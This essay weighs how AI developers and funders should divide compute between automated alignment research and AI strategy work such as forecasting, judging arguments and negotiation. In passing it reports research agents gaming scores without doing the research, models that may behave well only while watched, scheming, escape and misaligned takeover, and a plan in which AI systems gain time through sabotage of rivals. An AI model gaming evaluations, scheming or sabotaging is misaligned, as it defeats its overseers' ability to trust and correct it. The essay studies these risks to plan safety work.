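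A convincing argument is weaker evidence for its conclusion when it comes from an AI system that learned to please its graders than when it comes from a colleague. Readers usually know something about how a colleague works, including that the colleague was trying to get the answer right. Carlsmith compares judging the AI system's argument like a colleague's to a detective believing an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, which is a good reason only if the suspect couldn't have made up such a story.

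Experts also disagree about which alignment research is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals. When the researchers worked separately, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion of their disagreements and the removal of judgments they weren't confident about. It reached 77 percent for a final set of 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored clearly higher than the other.

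On that final set, the best AI model agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The margin of error is about ten points, so even this result could be luck. Claude Opus 5 did little better than chance, although it roughly matched the best human experts on the four TasteVal tasks when it could see its scores. The two benchmarks measure somewhat different skills, and a model that disagrees with the researchers may sometimes be right. Still, the contrast is what we would expect if AI systems are much better at research when they can see whether it is working.

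Developers could train models on benchmarks like this one. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers doubted that this would be enough, since models would already be much stronger if skill at one hard-to-check task carried over easily to others. Carlsmith suggests testing how far such skill carries over. Developers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check. The results would give some idea of how it would do on problems people can't check, assuming the model isn't deliberately behaving well while people are watching.

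Carlsmith takes some comfort in companies facing the same problem elsewhere. They want AI systems to design products and plan strategy, which are hard to score too, so they will pay for better ways of checking such work. But he worries that the solutions will come only after automated capabilities research has produced dangerous systems. Mistakes also do less harm in other fields. A flawed safety case could lead a developer to release a system that it can't take back, which is worse than wasting money on a flawed training run.

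Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar point with an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. That error lasted for decades without serious harm, but alignment researchers may find out that a theory was wrong only when a misaligned system is already in use.

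### What more compute would buy

Safety compute now produces better methods fairly reliably when there is a good way to score them. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without gaming them.

Chen and colleagues put the model fees for one agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours on each of ten failures would cost at most $9,600. Training for 1,601 methods took roughly 800 chip-hours, or a few thousand dollars at recent rental prices. Scoring the methods cost extra, but a developer could probably run the whole search a hundred times for a few million dollars. It would have much more trouble finding a thousand alignment failures with several good benchmarks each.

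Some of the failures that matter most have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may be too new or too rare in current models for anyone to have built a test, but may still become dangerous in a more capable successor. Agents that improve a score can't help until someone has noticed the problem and found a way to measure it.

AI systems are not yet ready to take over creating benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* studied agents doing this work and found that people still play a pivotal part, especially in coming up with the ideas. Bowkis and colleagues warn that once agents do invent their own measures, a hidden flaw in one would spread to every later method that agents optimized against it, and each of those methods would look like a success.

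Experiments and good measures are complements in alignment research, so as AI makes experiments cheaper, a larger share of the money should go to whatever is still scarce, which for now is mostly people with good judgment. The alignment researcher David Demitri Africa draws roughly this conclusion for funders. He would stop paying for capacity to carry out research and spend heavily on senior researchers who can set its direction.

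A safety team that has run out of good measures gains little from doubling its agents. Its spare compute would do more good in strategy work, if AI systems are useful there and people can check the results. This weakens the case for giving alignment research nearly all the compute, at least while the work that agents do well takes so little of it.

This work may become more expensive. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when an AI system has been working on a task for days, and measuring such a failure reliably could take many long runs on a frontier model. An attempt that took two days on 100 chips, instead of half an hour on one, would use 9,600 times as much compute. The 1,601 attempts would then need about 7.7 million chip-hours, or some $18 million at $2.35 per chip-hour. Alignment research could then use a very large budget, but only after someone had worked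 out what the long runs should measure.

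## What automated forecasting and strategy work has achieved

Whether strategy work is a good use of spare compute depends on how well AI systems do it. The clearest evidence comes from forecasting.

### Forecasting against experts

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions are about how a data series, such as a stock price or an interest rate, will change. Others come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and many of these concern one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts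 from several models and has another model analyze their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41 percent of the time.

In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score on questions from prediction platforms at about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better. An 80 percent forecast of something that happens scores 0.04. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the platform questions.

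Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the July result in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts were made in July 2024 by individuals working largely alone, though superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

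Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems rely on prediction markets. In earlier ForecastBench results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. In a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, an AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations described heavy reliance on market trackers. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to find fault, but its objection matters for AI safety. Questions such as whether a rival is hiding a data center have no busy market, so a system that mostly copies prices would be least useful on them.

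The forecasting platform Metaculus tests bots against up-to-date human forecasts, which it hides from the bots. In spring 2026, it compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best of 173 bots on 99 questions. It combines each team's forecasts and scores the teams against each other, with zero meaning they did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. Individual professionals still have an edge, but it has shrunk. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

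Some forecasters have raised their opinion of AI forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, and he thought they were close to human performance. He works with a company that makes one of these systems.

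AI systems also do well at predicting which businesses will attract money. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising funds on Kickstarter. Each AI model compared every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers gave the same information to 346 managers and three investors with MBAs, then waited to see how much each project raised.

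The human rankings correlated with the actual ranking at 0.04 to 0.45, while several models exceeded 0.60. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and ordered about 79 percent of pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60 percent for the best human forecaster. With only 30 projects, a rough 95 percent range for Gemini's correlation is 0.52 to 0.87. The managers came from an online panel and were not crowdfunding specialists.

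Kickstarter funding depends on how thousands of ordinary people react, and language models are trained on a lot of text about what such people like. They probably have less relevant information when the outcome depends on one leader's decision in a crisis.

### What short-term accuracy leaves open

The spring Metaculus questions all resolved between January and May. One was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A forecaster can estimate that from earlier quarters, but there is no comparable record for forecasting an intelligence explosion.

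Some forecasting habits that work well on ordinary questions could reduce accuracy on unprecedented ones. In its prompt, Metaculus tells the bots it builds that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for predicting next quarter's car sales, but it could be badly wrong in crunch time, when AI might produce a decade of technical progress in a year.

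Forecasts of rare events are also hard to test. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and another puts it at 0.5 percent. After ten years without a catastrophe, the evidence favors the second forecaster by only (0.995/0.95)^10, or about 1.6 to 1. A catastrophe would favor the first by 10 to 1, but by then the forecast would be of little use.

Even a good record on related questions may not show which forecasters to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines a 2022 contest in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about long-term risks to humanity. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. If they disagree about the rest of the century, these results give little reason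 to trust one group over the other.

However, some questions that matter in crunch time are short-term, such as whether a competitor will release a stronger model within two months. AI forecasters could help with these now, and people could check the forecasts against what happens. Anyone who wants an AI estimate of the chance of losing control of AI would still have to judge the reasoning behind it.

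### Choosing a strategy

Besides predicting what will happen, as a forecaster does, a strategist has to commit resources, live with the consequences and adjust. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 language models on a business-school simulation of a battery company. Over eight rounds, the player divides a research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80 percent of revenue at the start, and a new one. The researchers disguised the exercise so that models could not recognize it from their training data. They combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology into one score, and compared it with the results of 249 MBA students.

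Models improved for a while and then got worse. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, scored highest, and several models from that period beat the students' average. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all from later in 2025, scored below that average. They made high profits but invested too little in the new technology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at ranking Kickstarter projects, also did worse than the average student, so a model that predicts well which projects will succeed evidently won't always run a company well.

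This is only one simulation, and the models are now at least about a year old. The result also depends on how much weight growth gets in the score, because a player who cared only about profit might prefer the newer models' choices. Still, the bias would be bad in a strategic adviser because it might lead an AI system to recommend more of whatever alignment research currently gets the best scores, even as more capable models made new problems likely.

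### Judging arguments

Much of macrostrategy consists of arguments about questions that no experiment will soon settle. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rate the arguments instead of the conclusions, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. People can often agree that an objection to utilitarianism misses the point, even if they may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true.

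The dataset contained 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects including AI safety, ethics and politics. Experts rated, among other things, how central each critique's target was, how successfully the critique attacked it and whether its claims were correct. One text tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It argues that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline because a woman called Aunt Dahlia thinks he morally ought to, and she is never wrong.

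The experts gave almost no credit to the critique that the first premise already contains an "ought," because that premise only reports what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 gave the same critique 0.9 out of 1. The experts gave nearly full marks to another critique, that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise.

Cooper and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally better judges, but that letting a model "think" before answering made little difference. Their best guess was that developers mostly train this kind of thinking on mathematics and code, and that the skill does not carry over to judging.

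Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines an enlarged set of 1,461 critiques with tests of logical consistency and decision theory, the study of rational choice. Random guessing scores 0, and the researchers estimate that the best possible score is about 91, because even experts' ratings are noisy. In August 2026 the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected models to approach the ceiling on the critiques about a year later.

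A high score on the critiques mostly means agreeing with one researcher, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all of them, though other experts' ratings were fairly close to hers. Judging a critique of a given text seems easier than judging a research proposal, on which the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study at first agreed only 53 percent of the time. The index also tests whether a model can recognize a good argument rather than come up with one, as a strategist must.

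A modest amount of expert data can make a model a much better judge. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on a few hundred rated critiques, which closed about half the gap between it and Claude Opus 4.8. In one test, the share of AI-written critiques that the model scored at 0.9 or higher, among those an expert considered nearly worthless, fell from 29 percent before training to zero after. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just learned to distrust a particular style.

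The researchers hope to eventually use such judges to train models to argue better. They expect those models to find ways to get high ratings from the judges without reasoning well, much as the alignment agents found ways to raise their scores without doing the research.

### Negotiation

Negotiation tools are harder to assess. Forethought's tools for finding bargains and monitoring agreements are only designs, so they have no success rate to compare with the forecasting results.

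A laboratory trial would be fairly easy to score. Researchers could privately tell each negotiator how much every possible term is worth to them, and use those values to calculate the best available deal. If pairs achieved 70 percent of the possible joint gain on their own and 85 percent with an AI mediator, the mediator would have closed half of the gap.

A good result would be evidence that the mediator finds deals people miss, but only weak evidence that rival governments would show it their secrets or honor the deal. The trial should also test for misuse, since Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help people fix prices or plan coups.

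### Why these skills may lag

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably help less the further a task lies from machine learning and software engineering. In October 2025, her friends in machine learning were getting much more out of AI than she was when she used it to think, write emails and decide on grants. Much alignment research closely resembles ordinary machine learning, so this gap favors using AI for alignment while it lasts.

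AI systems are now nearly as good as the best human forecasters, even on questions that have little to do with software, such as car deliveries. Forecasting, like programming, provides quick feedback. A developer can train a model on whether its code runs, but Cotra thinks it is much harder to train one to carry out a year-long plan with a large team.

Developers have little material for training models in macrostrategy. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* points out that correct answers are hard to produce and that the training data contain few examples of great strategic thinking. Few people are good at such thinking, so the people who usually rate models' answers may not recognize it. Forethought thinks training would probably need dozens of times as many expert ratings as the original dataset of critiques provided.

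The original dataset had 1,458 ratings, and rating a short text took 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, collecting fifty times as many ratings would take about 12,150 hours and cost $1.8 million at $150 an hour. The difficulty would be finding the equivalent of six people with excellent judgment who were willing to rate arguments full time for a year.

### A plan to automate macrostrategy

Forethought proposes trying to make AI good at macrostrategy sooner. It suggests that better training data, benchmarks and supporting software could bring this forward by three to six months. AI systems could then help design institutions for digital minds, examine the risks of new technologies and come up with important new ideas.

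The preparation would include a plan for producing 100 times as much macrostrategy research as people produce today. Forethought also wants to reserve future computing power, secure early access to new models and train people to manage AI researchers. It would also build a reputation for reliable work, so that decision-makers might agree in advance to consider the results. It thinks that once models are good enough, funders should be willing to spend far more than $100 million on inference, which means running trained models.

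Forethought gives no calculation for the gain of three to six months. If crunch time lasted 12 months, as in Cotra's default picture, that gain would equal a quarter to half of it. The experiment with the small judge model makes some gain plausible, because a few hundred ratings were often enough for the model to match Claude Sonnet 4.5. But models are already improving at these tasks, so if a project took a year to collect its data, ordinary progress might make much of that data unnecessary.

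Most of the $100 million is for compute that will be needed later, when alignment researchers will probably want the same chips. The early work needs experts, software engineers and agreements with AI companies.

### How much strategy work would displace alignment experiments

A strategy agent mostly reads, searches and writes, which takes only inference, while an alignment agent also needs chips for its experiments.

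Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour in model fees for each alignment agent, and an H100 chip rented for about $2.35 an hour in March 2026. If strategy agents also cost $4 an hour, an experiment on 100 chips costs as much per hour as about 59 strategy agents. The table uses these prices to cost three amounts of strategy work. The last column shows how many two-day experiments on 100 chips the same money would buy, at about $11,300 each.

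| Strategy work for a year | Agent-hours | Cost | Equivalent experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on 1,000 questions, with ten agents spending an hour on each question every week | 520,000 | $2.1 million | 184 |
| 1,000 AI analysts working around the clock | 8.8 million | $35 million | 3,100 |
| Macrostrategy on a budget of $100 million | 25 million | $100 million | 8,900 |

The forecasting service is small enough that it would rarely compete with alignment research, but the analysts could. In the earlier example, agents searching for fixes to harder alignment failures needed 1,601 of these two-day experiments, which cost about $18 million. A group with $25 million a year could pay for that search and use the remaining $7 million to run about 200 strategy agents around the clock. Every additional 100 agents would displace about 310 experiments, or a fifth of the search.

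If alignment research stayed limited to half-hour training runs on single chips, the same group could run a hundred complete searches for a few million dollars and still afford more than 500 strategy agents. How soon the two kinds of work compete therefore depends heavily on the size of the alignment experiments.

It also depends on the price of a strategy agent. The alignment agents probably spent some of their time waiting for training runs, whereas a strategy agent might read and write continuously. At $20 an hour, the remaining $7 million would pay for only 40 agents. Forecasts vary in cost too. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, charges according to how much research each one needs.

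A very large compute budget may be hard to use well on forecasting. In the spring Metaculus contest, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer contest a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Csaszar and colleagues found that combining models' predictions did no better than using the best model. These results come from adding weaker forecasters, so they don't rule out gains from using more compute on a good one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate that adding research and forecasting software to a model puts it about nine months ahead of the model alone.

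Macrostrategy could use far more compute, but someone would have to sort the good ideas from the bad. At one memo per ten agent-hours, the 25 million agent-hours that $100 million buys would produce 2.5 million memos. If an expert needed ten minutes to judge each memo, judging them all would occupy about 200 experts for a year. AI judges would therefore have to reject most of the memos first, and if they overrated fluent but empty arguments, the experts would read weak memos while better ones were rejected.

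## Which work should come first

A developer can move AI workers between alignment and strategy from week to week. Two companies could each give strategy work 20 percent of their safety compute over a year and get very different results, because one did the work before deciding whether to train its next model and the other did it afterwards. A developer therefore needs to decide when to do each kind of work, as well as how much compute to give it. Timing matters most around crunch time, when AI becomes more useful and more dangerous at once.

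### When AI can help but can't take over

Better defenses against AI systems widen Carlsmith's "sweet spot," where AI systems can greatly improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity. AI labor can help build those defenses.

If people can slow AI development for only a limited time, the sweet spot is a good time to do it, because AI systems can then help safety researchers substantially but can't yet take over. But Carlsmith doubts that the total time available for slowing down is fixed. An early slowdown could make later ones easier, because governments would have practiced coordinating, some of the infrastructure would already exist, and stronger policies would seem more realistic. He also thinks people are right to be skeptical of a plan to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment.

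If coordination has an earlier sweet spot than alignment research, as Carlsmith suggests, strategy work's share of compute should peak first. AI systems would help arrange a slowdown, and alignment research would then use the time gained. The evidence for this order is mixed so far. AI systems do well at forecasting and at alignment problems with a clear score, but they judge alignment proposals poorly and have no comparable record in negotiation. The parts of both kinds of work that can be checked may come early instead.

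Another worry in Carlsmith's essay is that people may not be able to tell when they are in the sweet spot. A plan to redirect labor at the right moment fails if nobody recognizes that moment, so some forecasting and evaluation has to come first.

### How much time strategy work has to buy

Strategy work takes compute away from alignment research but may give that research more time. Suppose a company has a lead time of L months and would otherwise spend all its safety compute on alignment. It moves a share *s* to strategy, and this extends the lead time by *x* months. Total alignment labor changes from L to (1 − s)(L + x), so it rises only if

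x > L × s/(1 − s)

For example, if the lead time is six months and the strategy share is 20 percent, the strategy work has to gain more than 1.5 months. At a share of 5 percent, a gain of ten days would be enough, while at 50 percent it would have to gain another six months.

The break-even of 1.5 months assumes that an hour of AI labor is equally productive throughout. If models keep improving, the added months come at the end, when the models are most productive. If productivity doubles every three months, about as fast as the best models have recently improved at choosing experiments, the break-even falls to about three weeks. In a full pause, productivity would grow more slowly and the break-even would be closer to 1.5 months.

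The extra time also helps alignment researchers elsewhere, but only if the whole field gets it, as it would under an agreement. If the company does only a tenth of the world's useful alignment research, moving 20 percent of its labor to strategy work reduces the total by 2 percent, and four extra days make up for that.

But the extension is uncertain. Suppose strategy work either achieves nothing or persuades a government to act, which lengthens the lead time from 6 months to 18, roughly the step from Greenblatt's Plan C to his Plan B. Counting labor alone, giving strategy work a 20 percent share is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 12.5 percent. If the chance of finding a method grows with labor to the power 0.3, as in the earlier model, the threshold rises to about 18 percent, because tripling the time doesn't triple the chance of finding a method. Strategy work could also shorten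 the lead time, for example if a clumsy approach to a rival government convinced it that it was in a race.

Alignment might also need far more time than any single company has. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe alignment as probably solvable, but not in three months. If alignment needs several years of work, six months of undivided effort will fail, and so will seven and a half months. Only a long extension would help, and even a small chance of one could be worth a large share of the compute. If six months is enough, extra time is worth much less.

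Strategy work can be worth the labor it uses, even if it gains no time, if it shows researchers which alignment problem to work on. Suppose 60 percent of alignment labor currently goes to problems that turn out to matter. If analysis raises that to 75 percent, the company can give up 20 percent of its alignment labor and still do as much useful work as before (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). This analysis has to come early because it can't redirect work that researchers have already done.

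### One company's plan, phase by phase

*AI 2040*, which Axios previewed in July 2026, relies on governments agreeing to slow down. Two of its six authors, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, also wrote an alignment roadmap in case governments don't agree. It advises a responsible company that has a lead of 1 to 12 months and is willing to use some of it on safety. They call the roadmap a very rough draft and say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows it.

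| Phase | When it ends | Alignment work | Time-buying work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | AI triples the pace of AI research labor | Develop tests and model organisms | Show other companies and governments what AI can do |
| Mitigation and elicitation | The company stops making its AI more capable | Use AI for much of the research, and improve its reasoning on hard-to-check questions | Use AI on verification, policy and limiting the spread of dangerous AI |
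| Pause | People hand over to the AI systems | Rule out scheming, and test whether the AI can be trusted with open-ended work | Get governments to value and extend the pause |
| After handoff | No fixed end | AI systems align their successors | AI systems make deals with competitors or find other ways to hold them back |

Greenblatt and Larsen consider buying time important in every phase, especially the middle two. They count more than strategy work as buying time, including weapons research and faster industrial growth. Both could extend a country's lead, but they recognize that both are dangerous.

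During the preparation phase, AI systems are too weak to pose major existential risks or to speed up safety research dramatically. Strategy work therefore depends more on people, and AI mostly helps them with forecasts, drafts and demonstrations. Greenblatt and Larsen think AI may not become very useful for some ways of buying time, such as surveillance and cyber operations, until well after this phase. This is some evidence against there being an early period especially suited to coordination, although much of what they have in mind is closer to espionage or defense than to negotiation.

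In the mitigation and elicitation phase ("elicitation" means getting AI systems to do their best work), AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. In one of Greenblatt's estimates, the safety speedup is the capabilities speedup to the power 0.6. When AI makes capabilities labor 3 times as fast, safety research is about 1.9 times as fast. At 15 times, it is about 5 times as fast. Each month at the higher level brings more safety progress, but the gap between the two speedups is also wider. A company in this position gains a lot from staying at one level of capability for longer, so a month of delay is worth more than it was during preparation.

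By default, the company should pause when its AI systems are capable enough to do all AI research and technical safety research, even though it can't yet trust them to. Pausing later would give it more AI help in each month of the pause, but getting there carries more risk. Greenblatt and Larsen would slow down sooner if the company had an unusually large lead, and might also do so if a rival country depended on stealing American models, because the rival would slow down too. They would make the AI more capable before handing over to it if its limited ability was holding back the research, but not if people couldn't keep up with the results.

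Cotra would prefer many small pauses and redirections to a single pause. She told 80,000 Hours that inching upward in capability is better than stopping for ten years and then making a jump. A company could then reconsider its split at each step, after seeing what the new systems did well. Greenblatt and Larsen's single pause concentrates more of the safety work at the highest level of capability the company is willing to reach before handoff. Their plan makes more sense when the lead is a few months, and Cotra's when an agreement has provided years.

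### Handoff as a deadline

Handoff, when AI systems take over nearly all alignment research and strategic decisions, is the deadline for both kinds of work. Redwood Research recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. These systems might be no smarter than top human experts but could run more than 30 times as fast, so people would soon be too slow to contribute much.

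The systems don't have to be perfect at alignment research or strategy work. Redwood Research hopes for a starting point good enough that each generation makes the next better aligned and wiser, though it's uncertain whether such a starting point exists or how hard it is to reach.

Some strategic questions need a human answer before handoff. Redwood Research wants the AI systems to stay open to correction by some group of people or a human-run institution, such as part of the US government. Someone has to choose that group or institution, and finding one that other companies and countries might accept will take longer than working out a technical specification.

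The deadline also affects how much time there is to divide. A company with a six-month lead that leaves one month for its AI systems has five months for its own work. At a strategy share of 20 percent, strategy work then has to gain 1.25 months. It could gain them before or after handoff, because the AI systems can also gain time through policy, agreements or sabotage of rivals. A company that expected them to be good at this could do less strategy work before handoff.

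Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that most companies will deliberately decide on a handoff. They expect companies to keep improving their AI until people can no longer follow what it is doing. The deadline could then pass unannounced, which is a reason to schedule work by the AI's capability rather than by the planned handoff date.

### What can't wait

Work that institutions must act on has the earliest deadlines. Suppose a legislature needs 18 months to pass a law, and the new regulator then needs a year to hire and train inspectors. The analysis behind the law has to be ready two and a half years before the first inspection. If crunch time lasts 12 months, that analysis must begin well before AI reaches its most useful level.

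The same is true of treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft text for an agreement that might postpone superintelligence for decades. It presents the agreement as an end goal and sets out stages leading up to it, since countries will not adopt it all at once. AI could make later drafts much better, but governments can't go back and complete early stages they missed.

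A warning also has to arrive before the decision it concerns. An accurate estimate that the next model will be too dangerous is very useful before the company trains the model, less useful once the company has it, and almost useless after the model has escaped. An AI forecaster can produce the estimate in an hour, but executives need time to check it and agree on a response. They could agree on some of the response in advance, for instance by writing down which test result would make them pause.

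*Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on priorities for AI strategy researchers, proposes that they work "just in time," concentrating on decisions people must make before AI greatly expands the world's capacity for strategic research. For concreteness, the essay puts the end of this early period shortly after that capacity reaches 100 times its present level, perhaps in about five years but possibly anywhere from 1.5 to 15. The timely questions include which checks and balances AI will weaken and which early choices will be hard to reverse, while the question of how to divide up galaxies can wait.

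Much research on aligning superintelligence can also wait, according to the essay, but research on whether nearer-term systems are safe enough to trust can't. Urgent strategy and alignment questions should therefore come before distant questions of either kind, rather than all strategy work coming before all alignment work.

### The case for waiting

A later model may do in an afternoon what takes today's model a month. Carlsmith lists starting too early as one way to waste time on AI safety, because some projects would be far more efficient after one more step in AI capability. Waiting is especially attractive when the answer isn't needed soon and current AI struggles with the question, as it does with much of macrostrategy.

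Early analysis can also become outdated. Greenblatt and Larsen base their priorities for the mitigation and elicitation phase on many guesses, including that nobody has yet caught a model scheming, that models do some of their reasoning in a form people can't read, and that the US government is willing to act aggressively against less careful developers. If several of these guesses turn out wrong, people will have to redo much of the plan. A company could limit the waste by doing little detailed planning and more work on things that would stay useful if circumstances changed, such as a forecasting system or a way to verify agreements.

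The calculation can also include the chance that later AI will redo the work. In the discussion of the just-in-time essay, one reader supposed a 50 percent chance that AI would eventually do over 100 times as much work on a question, and a 50 percent chance that it would add nothing. Working on the question now is then worth about half as much as if no help were coming. With logarithmic returns, where each doubling of effort adds the same value, people should do half as much work. At a 90 percent chance of help, they should do a tenth as much.

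The chance that later AI will replace today's work changes the split only if it is higher for one kind of work than the other. In the earlier model, strategy got 25 percent of the compute. If there is a 50 percent chance that later AI makes today's strategy work redundant, and no such chance for alignment work, strategy's share falls to 14 percent. If both face the same chance, it stays at 25 percent. Alignment work that agents can score automatically looks fairly easy to redo later, so the case for waiting applies to that work too.

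The reader thought it was hard to be more than 90 percent sure that help would arrive in time. Outsiders might not get access to the best models, people might need the answer earlier than expected, or AI might improve at engineering long before it improved at philosophy. Anyone working on such a question now should plan for those cases, because that is when the work will matter.

Another rule is to start with the work at which AI is improving more slowly, provided that AI can already do it well enough to be useful. Suppose a company can use this month's compute for one kind of work and next month's for the other. Suppose also that by next month its AI will be four times as good at alignment but only twice as good at strategy. If the company does strategy first, it gets one unit of strategy work and four of alignment. If it does alignment first, it gets one unit of alignment work and two of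 strategy. Even though AI is improving at both, doing strategy first is better unless strategy work is much scarcer than alignment work.

### Filling gaps in what AI can do

Cotra suggested that during crunch time, developers could use AI's skill at AI research to fill gaps in its other skills. She told 80,000 Hours that this might justify advancing capabilities a little further, if developers directed more of the gains toward protective work and the systems remained controllable.

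If closing the gap takes three months, a company with a year of crunch time has nine months left to use the result, and a company with three months has none. The attempt to close the gap could also fail completely. Cotra describes AI systems that are brilliant at AI research but poor at everything else, including safety research that resembles AI research. Developers would then know that crunch time had started but have no AI they could use for protective work before a much more general system arrived.

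Greenblatt and Larsen give a reason to start sooner. If handoff requires good reasoning on hard-to-check questions and AI is especially bad at this, AI may already be speeding up AI research enormously by the time it reasons well enough for handoff. Improving this skill early would let a company hand over at a lower level of general capability, when the AI is probably less likely to scheme. Alignment research needs the same skill, so the work of improving it could draw on compute for both alignment and strategy.

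Greenblatt and Larsen suggest a test in which a model with no knowledge of anything after 2005 proposes strategies for AI, and people judge whether the ideas look sensible in hindsight. Training on such tasks is risky because better reasoning could also speed up AI development, make a misaligned system better at deception, or help someone plan a coup. Greenblatt and Larsen want people to pursue such training only with care.

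Automated researchers can speed up training, but not the collection of human judgments. Forethought thinks macrostrategy needs expert ratings that would take about six people a year to produce, and in Cotra's default picture crunch time lasts a year. A developer that wants to use these ratings during crunch time has to start collecting them beforehand, which takes almost no compute.

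## How a developer and an outside funder should choose differently

A developer and an outside funder could agree about how useful alignment research and strategy work are and still be right to divide their compute differently, because each can do some of the work better than the other and leave some of the rest to the other.

### What each does better

A developer can do alignment research on models that nobody outside has, as Chen and colleagues did with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It can also put a successful method straight into its next model, while an outside group first has to persuade a developer to try it.

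A developer also has an advantage in strategy work, because it knows how fast its own research is going and what its unreleased models can do. But it has a stake in the conclusions. It can carry on as planned if it concludes that rivals will race whatever happens, whereas it may lose revenue and perhaps its lead if it concludes that the next model is too dangerous to train. Giving the analysis to AI workers doesn't remove the problem, since the developer trains them, chooses their questions and decides who reads the answers.

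The company may also keep its pace of research advances private. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that developers would hesitate to publish this figure because a high number would attract competitors' attention and a low one would discourage investors.

Some evidence suggests that commercial interests affect developers' safety promises. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their AI approached a dangerous level, some of them citing what competitors might do. It also recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute isn't neutral either, since it is an advocacy group that called for a six-month pause in 2023. And a company could weaken a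 pledge for an honest reason, such as deciding that pausing alone would achieve nothing. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's reason is honest, so they may not trust a developer's analysis even when it is right.

A funder can pay for analysis by people who don't profit from the answer, but its investments and the models it uses could still compromise its independence. A funder that held shares in Nvidia or other AI companies to hedge against rising compute prices would lose money if its analysts persuaded governments to slow AI down. Its AI analysts would also probably run on a developer's models. Forethought proposes an independent organization to test models for sabotage and hidden loyalties. Until one exists, a funder could at least put important questions to models from several companies.

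A developer's conflict of interest matters less where outsiders can check the work. Its AI workers can forecast next month's benchmark scores or try to defeat an inspection method, and anyone can see how well they did. Outsiders are better placed to make broad judgments, such as whether the world needs a pause in AI development. They are also better placed to do some alignment work, such as assessing a developer's model, because the developer has an interest in a reassuring result.

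### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that it never received anything close to the promised amount.

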